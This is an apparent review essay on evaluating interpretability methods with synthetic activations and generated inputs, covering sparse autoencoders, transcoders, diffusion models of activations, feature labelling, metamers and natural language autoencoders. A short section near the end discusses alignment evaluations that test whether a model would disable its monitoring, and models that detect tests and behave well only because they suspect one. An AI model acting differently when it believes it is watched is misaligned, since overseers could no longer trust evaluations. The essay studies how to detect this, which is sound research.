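A low reconstruction error means that sums of latents can copy existing activations, but not necessarily that the latents can be separated and recombined. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) use GPT-2 small to test the "bag of SAE latents" hypothesis, that an activation is just a sum of a few independent features. If the hypothesis is true, a new sum with similar strengths should be hard to tell from a real activation.

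### Synthetic activations in GPT-2

Their tests build on two observations by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, who pushed an early activation in GPT-2 gradually away from its natural value and watched the final layer. The final activation changed little at first, a region called an activation plateau, and then jumped. Real activations have plateaus around them, but random points with the same mean and covariance don't. The jump also comes sooner when the push is towards another real activation than when it is towards a random point, so the network is more sensitive to some directions than others. The plateaus may exist because overlapping features interfere with each other and training has made the network robust to small amounts of interference.

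A synthetic activation can therefore be compared with real ones in two ways, which I'll need names for: the jump test pushes a real activation towards the synthetic one, and the plateau test pushes the synthetic one away from where it started. The jump test works like this:

1. Run GPT-2 small on a random ten-token prompt and record the residual stream at the last token, just before layer 1. Call this activation A.
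2. Choose a target activation, and let D be the direction from A to the target, scaled to length 1.
3. Replace A with A + 0.5nD, for each n from 0 to 100, and run the remaining layers.
4. Record the step n at which the final activation is moving away from its normal value fastest.

Giglemiani and colleagues ran 1,000 of these perturbations for each kind of target. They measured distance in the final layer rather than changes in the predicted probabilities, because the probabilities gave a step-shaped curve even when they perturbed the final layer, which has no later layers to correct errors.

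Three methods produce the synthetic targets. Each encodes A with the SAE, then replaces A's active latents with others at the same strengths.

- *Random latents.* Choose the replacements at random.
- *Sparsity-matched.* Replace each latent with one of the ten that are active about as often.
- *Structured.* Take the 100 latents that are active about as often as A's strongest one, and choose the one whose cosine similarity to it is closest to 0.42, the average similarity between two real activations. Then replace each remaining latent with one that has the same similarity to the new strongest latent as the old one had to the old strongest latent.

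They scored each recipe by comparing its distribution of jump steps with the distribution for real targets. The score is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Target | Average jump step | Distance from real, fixed steps | Distance from real, relative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
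| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random point | 52.5 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Sparsity-matched | 49.6 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Structured | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With fixed steps, samples come closer to passing when their recipe copies more structure from real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that real activations have structure that a bag of latents lacks.

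The last column weakens that conclusion. A more distant target takes more fixed steps to reach, which can delay the jump whatever the target is made of. The relative version removes this effect by dividing every path into 100 equal parts, so step 50 is always halfway. In this version, random latents come closer to real activations than either of the more careful recipes. Giglemiani and colleagues write that matching sparsity still helps here, but their scores indicate the opposite. Much of the structured recipe's advantage seems to come from the 0.42 rule, which puts the target at a realistic distance from A. Without that rule, the recipe scored 0.31 with fixed steps and 0.17 with relative ones, the best relative score of any recipe.

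The plateau test pushes the activation being tested towards a random one and measures how many steps it takes for the final activation to move by 20 units. Real activations took the most steps. Structured samples, which had nearly passed the jump test with fixed steps, took about as many as random points, and sparsity-matched samples took fewer.

The same samples can do well on one test and badly on the other because the tests put different activations into the network. Real targets were about 40 units from A on average, and the jump towards them came after about 20 units. The jump test therefore mostly measures the network's response to points halfway between A and the target. The plateau test puts the synthetic activation itself into the network, so it tests more directly whether the network responds to the sample as it would to a real activation.

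The failure comes from the choice of latents, since adding latents together can produce realistic activations. When Giglemiani and colleagues used SAE reconstructions of real activations as targets, the distance from real was only 0.02 with fixed steps and 0.11 with relative steps. The reconstructions also had plateaus. The structured recipe matches each latent's similarity to the strongest latent but doesn't reproduce the similarities among all the latents, and it ignores which latents tend to occur together.

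A bag test can fail even when the latents are right. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies. A feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't both be active. Someone who knew every feature exactly but sampled them independently would still produce activations that the generator never makes. The GPT-2 results are evidence against the assumption that latents activate independently, and they cover only one layer and one token position of a small model.

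### How bad are reconstruction errors?

Reconstructions look less realistic in another comparison. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes GPT-2's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point the same distance from the original. This puzzled researchers because it suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the network needs, and some called the errors pathological.

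Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but argued that the random points were a poor baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a direction chosen uniformly at random ignores this. They instead moved the activation along the difference between two other real activations, x₁ and x₂. If activations are sums of features, this difference is also built from feature directions:

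x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σ [fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)] dᵢ,

where fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in x. They also tried the difference between two random points with a realistic covariance. Both baselines generally changed the predictions by an amount closer to the effect of the SAE error. At layer 6 the effects were nearly the same, but the match varied considerably between layers.

An SAE's reconstruction errors may be no worse than other realistic changes of the same size, but they aren't random noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm.

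A push from A towards a target T follows the direction T − A, so it removes some of A as well as adding some of T. Lee and Heimersheim also found that pushes that include this subtraction changed the output more than pushes that don't. Without the subtraction, real and covariance-matched random directions had almost the same effect at layer 6. The jump test subtracts A for every kind of target, so its large gap between real activations and random points may partly reflect how each target relates to A. However, that gap was measured at layer 1, which may behave differently from layer 6.

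Another response to reconstruction error is to train the SAE to preserve the network's output instead of the activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that the latents of these end-to-end SAEs had no more influence on the output than those of ordinary ones. They also note that the simplest end-to-end version might cause the later layers to compute the output differently.

### Trained latents against random ones

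Researchers can most easily check whether an SAE finds the right features when they already know what those features are. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all from among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, recovered 43%.

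When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 out of 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of the features it has learned are wrong.

Nobody has the list of features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones that had partly random components. They used activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder's. A third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting value stayed at or above 0.8.

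| Measure | Baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well a written description predicts when a latent is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well a single latent identifies a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they look, because the soft-frozen baseline isn't very random. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a learned component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The fully frozen baselines are stricter controls, and they did clearly worse on some measures, explaining only about 60% of the variance. With a frozen decoder, the score for changing facts also fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. But in at least one setting, a frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at identifying concepts, with both scoring 0.70.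 With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

The benchmarks also have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated standard evaluations on an SAE for the same layer of Gemma. When the task was to identify a concept from a single latent, two single-run scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, slightly more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. Two other benchmarks delete latents to test whether only the intended concept is impaired. When they deleted 500 latents, their scores fell as training went on.

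Training SAEs after reconstruction stops improving may help. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that reconstruction on a small arithmetic transformer stopped improving by epoch 20. At that point, SAEs trained from different random starts agreed no more than random dictionaries would, but their agreement kept rising for over 1,000 epochs, to 2.44 times the random level.

All this limits what the near-perfect scores of SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 can show. A good reconstruction is close to a real activation whichever directions the SAE used to build it, so the network may process it much as it would the real one, even if the SAE's latents aren't the features the network uses.

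### Replacing a network's MLPs with features

Anthropic's circuit tracing method builds activations from features throughout a network, not just at one point. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

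ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where a_k contains the strengths of the features that read from layer k, and W_{k→ℓ} contains the directions they write to at layer ℓ.

Replacing every MLP output with these predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the 50% figure doesn't measure agreement on ordinary text. Errors also accumulate, because each layer receives activations that earlier predictions have distorted.

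A *local* replacement model is used to study a particular prompt. It adds each layer's prediction error back in as a constant, and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. These changes guarantee that its output on that prompt matches the original model's exactly, so the match provides no evidence that the features are right.

An informative test is to disturb both models in the same way and compare the resulting changes. One layer after the disturbance, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew substantially over later layers. In a separate check on 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature. The method therefore describes short steps in the computation reasonably well but is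 less reliable over long chains of steps.

Its error terms and fixed attention patterns can also hide the important part of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option. When the model refused a scrambled-text request for malware, almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

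Even a replacement model with no error could work differently from the original, as Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. Dearstyne, Maher and colleagues, in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrate it with a two-layer network whose weights they set by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d).

The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The real network needs its second layer and can't produce an answer when the neuron there is deleted.

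The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because it increases little when an active feature also writes to another layer. If the penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output directions joined into one vector, writing equally strongly to two layers multiplies that length by √2, or about 1.41, whereas using two separate features would double the total. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders that each covered a single layer had similar numbers throughout. This fits the explanation but is indirect evidence, because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2.

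In the discussion of that work, one commenter argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than the two it was built for. The researchers replied that the circuit and the network can use different methods even if their outputs agree on new inputs. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model carries out intermediate steps or has memorised the answer.

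### Realistic samples without an explanation

More recent work generates activations without naming any features. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators, on a billion activations from the middle layers of two Llama language models. During training, they mix a real activation z₀ with random noise ε,

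z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε,

and the diffusion model learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, it starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in the opposite direction.

Luo and colleagues call the samples "near-indistinguishable" from real activations. They base this partly on plots and partly on the Fréchet distance, where lower is better.

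| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Best generated samples | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The generated samples are closer to real activations than the SAE reconstructions are, even though the reconstructions started from real activations. But for both models, the samples' distance is still more than twice that of other real activations.

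The Fréchet distance is also a weak test of realism, because it depends only on the mean and covariance of each set. Points drawn from a normal distribution with the right mean and covariance would score as well as real activations, but in GPT-2 such random points had no proper plateaus. A plateau test on the generated samples would be more informative. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models of proteins and also uses Fréchet distance to evaluate its samples.

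Luo and colleagues mixed real activations half and half with noise, restored them with the diffusion model, put them back into the language model and measured how much its loss rose. The loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for an SAE. This is good evidence that the diffusion model can repair a damaged activation, but the test, like SAE reconstruction, starts from a real activation.

A sample is evidence for an explanation of the network only if the explanation determined what went into the sample. Luo and colleagues count it as a strength that their method makes no assumptions about how features are arranged, but this also means that its samples, however realistic, can't confirm such assumptions or support any particular explanation.

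A researcher could combine the two approaches by adding up hypothesised features and then repairing the result with a diffusion model to make it more natural. Luo and colleagues do something similar for steering, which means adding a direction to an activation to change the language model's behaviour. Repairing the steered activations gave more fluent text for the same strength of the intended concept. In a test of an explanation, though, the repair might add correlations that the explanation left out, so the samples could pass even if the explanation was incomplete. One control would be to repair samples built from deliberately wrong features. If those also passed, the passes would be due to the diffusion model.

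A safer use is to check samples before trusting a result. Luo and colleagues suggest a high diffusion loss could flag unusual activations, which might reveal when a swapped or built activation is off-distribution. Their current model processes one token position at a time, so it would miss an activation that is ordinary by itself but doesn't fit the rest of the text.

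## Inputs built from hypothesised features

Researchers can also use an explanation to create a whole input. If a unit in an image network detects curves, a drawing of a curve should activate it. If a researcher has labelled an SAE latent "legal text", newly written legal text should activate it. Using a real input avoids synthetic activations that no input could produce, but whoever makes the input has to fill in many details that the explanation doesn't mention.

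### From textures to curve detectors

Vision scientists ran this kind of test on people long before anyone ran it on networks. In the 1960s, Béla Julesz proposed that two textures look alike to people if they share certain image statistics. Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli (2000) turned this idea into a procedure in *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*. They summarised a photograph of a texture, such as bark, with about 700 numbers, which mostly describe how the responses of filters at different scales, orientations and positions vary together. They then adjusted random noise until it had the same numbers. If the numbers capture what people see in the texture, the result should look like another piece of the same bark.

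Portilla and Simoncelli also left out one group of statistics at a time and found textures that they could no longer reproduce without it. If a synthesised texture looks different from the original, the list of statistics lacks something people notice. A match is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because it covers only the textures and viewing conditions tested.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) generated synthetic images of curves with many radii and orientations and recorded how each unit in a family of image classifier units responded. Each unit responded most to curves near its preferred orientation and less as the curve turned away from it. Together, the units covered the full circle of orientations.

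Drawings let the researchers vary orientation while keeping everything else fixed, but the network had learned from photographs, so they also rotated photographs that activated the units and sorted hundreds of images by hand to check that strong activations came from curves. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand, following their account of how the real ones work. The artificial units responded much like the originals.

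### Scoring a label by its examples

Nobody can draw stimuli by hand for thousands of units, so researchers now use generative models. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, give a unit's label to a text-to-image model, feed the resulting images to the network and compare the unit's activations with those on ordinary photographs. Their main score is

AUC = P(a generated image activates the unit more than a photograph does),

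with one image of each kind drawn at random. A useless label scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A second score, the mean activation difference (MAD), measures how far the average activation rises, in standard deviations of the activations on photographs.

They checked the method on output units, where the correct label is known because each unit stands for one class. Across four networks, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98–0.99 and random labels 0.44–0.49. This is an easy case, though, because the networks were trained to make each unit respond to its class, and most of the classes are objects that a generator can depict.

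One study compared three automatic labelling methods on units just before the output of six networks. Two averaged between 0.73 and 0.96, depending on the network. The third, MILAN, averaged 0.44–0.65. Its labels included "white areas" and "nothing", which are hard for an image generator to illustrate, so a low score may result from the generator's limits as well as from a poor label.

Similar tests on language models often show that a label is too broad. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) describes a feature that responds to the expression "under one's belt" but is labelled "belt". Text written from that label mostly uses the word in other senses and doesn't activate the feature well. Checking the label against natural text didn't expose the problem, because the strongly activating passages contained the word "belt".

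Puri and colleagues score generated text with a measure they call clarity, which they define as |2 × AUC − 1|. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average clarity fell from 0.57 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents to 0.46 for one with about 65,000. They suspect that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes the latents harder to describe precisely.

A failed example can also help correct the label. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents propose several labels for a latent, write text to test each one, measure the activations and revise the labels. One latent in Qwen3-4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agents tried "won't" and "don't", but neither activated it, and they concluded that the latent detects only "can't".

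The agents' labels did better than those from Neuronpedia, a public site that catalogues SAE latents. At layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the score for writing text that activates the latent was 0.67 with the agents' labels and 0.12 with Neuronpedia's. That was the largest gain in the study, which sampled only ten latents per layer. At layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, the agents' labels scored only 0.23. The comparison favours the agents because they revised their labels using much the same test. On a different measure, predicting how strongly existing text activates the latent, the gap at layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B was smaller, with the agents' labels scoring 0.68 and Neuronpedia's 0.52.

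### Labels that are too narrow

Generated examples are much worse at revealing that a label is too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a unit that responds to pets and a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Pictures fitting the label that activate the unit | Activating pictures that fit the label | Overlap |
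|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Cat | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one. It is the only column that singles out "pet". A test with generated examples corresponds to the first column, where "dog" scores as well as "pet" because every generated dog will activate the unit. For the same reason, if a unit responds to two unrelated things, a label that names only one of them can get a perfect score.

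Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by randomly removing half of the examples that fit a correct label, which should make the score worse. A score passed if it got worse for more than 90% of units. The kind of AUC used in *CoSy* got worse for only 53% of units, and MAD for 60%. Five scores, including correlation and overlap, passed both this test and the opposite one, in which wrong examples were added.

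To calculate any of the five, a researcher has to know which ordinary inputs have the feature, and generating new examples doesn't show that. Generated and natural examples therefore work best together, since generated ones expose faulty labels like "n't" and natural ones expose those like "dog".

The difference matters once researchers optimise for the generated examples. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a label for a unit, generates five images from the label, and uses the unit's average activation on them to guide the next proposal. For one unit, the best starting labels were "pool table", which scored 0.88, and "dumbbell", which scored 0.72. At the third step the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46.

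Over six combinations of network and training data, the method reached an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the best earlier method. Choosing the best label from the starting vocabulary gave 0.90, so the search seems to have helped. Zaigrajew and colleagues also had a separate model rate how well each real photograph fits the label, then correlated those ratings with the unit's activations. The average correlation was 0.045 before the search and 0.047 after it. The search found labels that were better at producing activating images, but hardly better at predicting the unit's response to photographs.

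A label that correctly describes what activates a feature may not describe how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on text about business and competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. The feature seems to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

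They therefore tested labels in two ways. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five activated it more on average. For outputs, they amplified the feature while the model was writing, and a judge had to pick the resulting text from three options using only the label. Labels based on strongly activating text did better on inputs, and labels based on the tokens that the feature promotes did better on outputs. Combining both kinds of information usually gave the best results.

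Generated inputs can also activate features that the inputs in a dataset don't. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used labels based on outputs to find inputs that activate supposedly "dead" features in Gemma 2, for which earlier searches had found no activating inputs.

### Replacing part of a real input

A researcher can also keep most of a real input and generate only the part under test. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) tests whether a patch of an image or a word in a text matters to a classifier's output. Burns and colleagues draw the replacement from a generative model conditioned on the rest of the input, so that the result still looks natural.

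Their more thorough procedure draws K replacements and calculates

p = (1 + number of replacements that score at least as high as the original) / (K + 1).

If none of 100 replacements scores as high as the original, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Running a large generative model that many times for every patch is expensive, so a faster version draws one replacement per patch and records the drop in score, z. If a patch doesn't matter, z is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. The procedure selects every patch with z at or above the lowest threshold z* for which

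(1 + number of patches with z ≤ −z*) / (number of patches with z ≥ z*) ≤ α,

where α is the proportion of false selections the researcher will accept. With ten patches above the threshold and one below its negative, the ratio is 2/10, which is just acceptable for α = 0.2. The guarantee requires the differences to be independent, which neighbouring patches may violate, but in simulations the error rate stayed below the 20% target or barely exceeded it.

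In one photograph of two impalas, the classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.904. Replacing the impala on the right lowered this to 0.307, while replacing the one on the left lowered it only to 0.898. LIME, a method for finding important parts of an input, had selected the impala on the left.

A poor replacement can mislead, as in a test on a photograph of an airship. Replacing the airship reduced the probability from 0.970 to 0.052, as expected. But replacing a patch of plain sky reduced it to 0.811, and the test selected that patch too. The generator had filled the patch with something unrealistic, so the new material, rather than the loss of the sky, probably caused the drop.

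A very good generator can cause the opposite error. If "terrible" is removed from a scathing film review, a language model that reads the rest of the review may well replace it with "awful". The classifier's output then won't change, and "terrible" will look unimportant. The test measures whether a word adds anything to what its surroundings already imply.

Generators have improved since then, and later work applied the idea to models that write text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested methods that rank the words of an input by importance. They masked the top-ranked 10% of tokens and had a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps to change the first model's answer. If that failed, they masked another 10%, up to half the text. With a better ranking, the editor should be able to change the answer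 by replacing fewer tokens.

An input counted as off-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original texts. The results below are for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B on sentences from film reviews, and each range covers three ranking methods.

| What replaced the important tokens | Off-distribution inputs |
|---|---|
| Words from an editor model | 1–11% |
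| Nothing (tokens deleted) | 20–81% |
| Nothing (tokens kept but hidden from attention) | 63–81% |
| A placeholder for an unknown or masked word | 93–100% |

When the same base model was fine-tuned on the task, no replacement method gave more than 2.3%, so the damage depends a lot on the model. Masking words in order of the size of the output's gradient changed the fine-tuned model's answer after about 34% of the tokens on average, compared with about 45% for random rankings. Two widely used methods, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, did no better than random.

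Fluent text can still be misleading, because the editor is given the target answer. It might replace "shown" with "ruined" in "The film was shown on Friday", which would change the answer even though "shown" had nothing to do with the original answer. The comparison with random rankings partly controls for this, since the editor can make the same kind of replacement there.

Image editing models have similar problems. Zaigrajew and colleagues used one to edit the object named in a unit's label out of photographs. Removing a volcano reduced the activation of the "volcano" unit to nearly zero. In other cases the editor left the object in place or changed unrelated parts of the scene. It sometimes also changed the resolution, which may have lowered the activation by itself.

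### Details that come from the generator

Every generated example has properties that the label doesn't specify. A generated image includes a background, a camera angle and a style, and a unit may respond to those. This is another case of correlated features, except that the generator creates the correlation.

Zaigrajew and colleagues measured part of this effect. Their method and the *CoSy* benchmark normally both generate images with Stable Diffusion XL. When they searched for labels with a different generator but left the benchmark unchanged, the average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93. The two sets of labels did about equally well on real photographs, so the shared generator had raised the score slightly without improving the labels.

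One precaution is to generate the comparison examples too, so that both sets share the patterns typical of the generator's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do this with their neutral sentences. Puri and colleagues use natural text instead, because a language model asked to avoid a concept may write about it anyway. A simple solution is to generate the comparison set from unrelated labels, so that the generator is not told to avoid anything. Any difference in activation is then more likely to come from the feature in the label.

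### Inputs that take another path

Some constructed inputs activate the right unit through a different computation. This is a particular worry for feature visualisation, in which researchers adjust an image's pixels to maximise a unit's activation and then treat the result as a picture of what the unit detects.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) made feature visualisation produce misleading pictures in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a small circuit to a network. The circuit detects whether an image is a photograph or a visualisation. The unit under study behaves as before on photographs, but on visualisations the circuit switches to a different signal. The procedure then produces whatever picture the researchers chose in advance, which would mislead anyone who used it to infer what the unit does on photographs.

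They then looked for a similar split in an unmodified network by comparing activations layer by layer. Through much of the network, a class's visualisation and photographs of that class produced activations no more alike than those produced by photographs of different classes. The activations became similar only towards the output, so a researcher who checked only the final unit would have missed the earlier difference.

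That limitation applies to one of the checks in *CoSy*. Kopf and colleagues found that generated images of a class activated its output unit about as strongly as photographs did, with the generated images slightly higher. Generated images look far more natural than most feature visualisations, so the network may well process them as it does photographs, but comparing output activations can't establish this. Comparing activations in earlier layers too would be a better test.

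Matching the activations also doesn't guarantee that an input has the feature a person would name. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used a procedure much like texture synthesis. The procedure starts from noise and adjusts it until a network's activations at a chosen layer match those for a natural image or sound. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer, which here is the network.

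People then classified the metamers, choosing from 16 categories in the image experiments. They could usually recognise metamers matched at an early layer, but those matched at late layers were mostly unrecognisable, and many looked like noise. Training networks to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes designed to cause errors, made their metamers easier to recognise, but not fully recognisable. Other networks also often failed to recognise metamers made from a given network, so much of what each network ignores seems to be specific to that network.

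Metamers raise the problem of the narrow label again, in a form that natural data can't solve. A unit labelled "dog" may respond to generated dogs, to all the dogs in the dataset and to almost nothing else there, yet respond just as strongly to patterns that nobody would call a dog and that no photograph contains. These extra responses hardly matter for predicting what the network does with ordinary photographs, but they matter a great deal if someone may be designing inputs to exploit them.

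### Tests that the model recognises

Alignment evaluations also use built inputs. For example, to test whether a model would disable its own monitoring, a developer writes a scenario that gives the model an opportunity and a reason to do so. The result supports a claim about real use only if the model treats the scenario as it would treat a real situation.

Models sometimes notice that a scenario is artificial. Suppose that in 96% of the cases in an alignment evaluation, a model considers the possibility that it is being evaluated. If it behaves well partly because it suspects a test, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do without that suspicion.

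A rate of 96% wouldn't by itself show that the model can tell tests from real use. If the model had the same suspicion in 96% of real tasks, the suspicion would carry no information about which was which. If the rate in real tasks were only 2%, the suspicion would multiply the odds that a case was a test by 48. A developer would therefore have to measure the rate on comparable real tasks as well. Even equal rates wouldn't rule out the ability to tell them apart, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

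## Written explanations judged by rebuilding the activation

Because a model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so, researchers would like to find such suspicions in its activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two language models. The verbalizer receives a single activation and describes it in English, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA encodes an activation and then reconstructs it, but the encoding is English text instead of a list of latents.

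The rebuilt activation is a sample generated from a written explanation, but the score depends only on how close its numbers are to those of the original activation, not on how the network responds to it.

### Training the two halves

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation,

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is an activation scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and R(z) is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

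FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer is a full copy that receives the activation in place of one word of a fixed prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the verbalizer's description as input, and a simple learned transformation turns its final state into the reconstructed activation.

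Plain copies don't work. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict the next word. They trained the verbalizer to write these lists from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. Claude was given only the text, so its lists were guesses about what the activations contained.

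After this warm start, reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer without reference descriptions. It rewards descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error and penalizes drifting too far from the verbalizer's initial writing style. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from the new descriptions. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

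The objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

### What the descriptions get right and wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions reveal facts that should be in the activations, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. Performance improved during training on all five evaluations, though sometimes only slightly. On one, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the whole conversation would probably do well on all five, so these results are more useful for comparing NLAs than for showing that they reveal anything new.

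The descriptions are often wrong about details. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about finer details. One description of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because those claims are more likely to be true.

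The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was noisy. False claims related to the text also helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did.

These checks all test claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Claims about what the model is planning or suspecting, which are the ones auditors care about, are much harder to verify.

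### Putting the rebuilt activation back

One way to test a claim about a plan is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, and made matching changes such as carrots to cheese. They then rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference, Δ, to the real one:

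h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited description is a stricter test than steering. Replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had found the rhyme plan. Steering may have worked on Opus 4.6 where replacement failed because steering subtracts one reconstruction from another, which cancels any errors they share.

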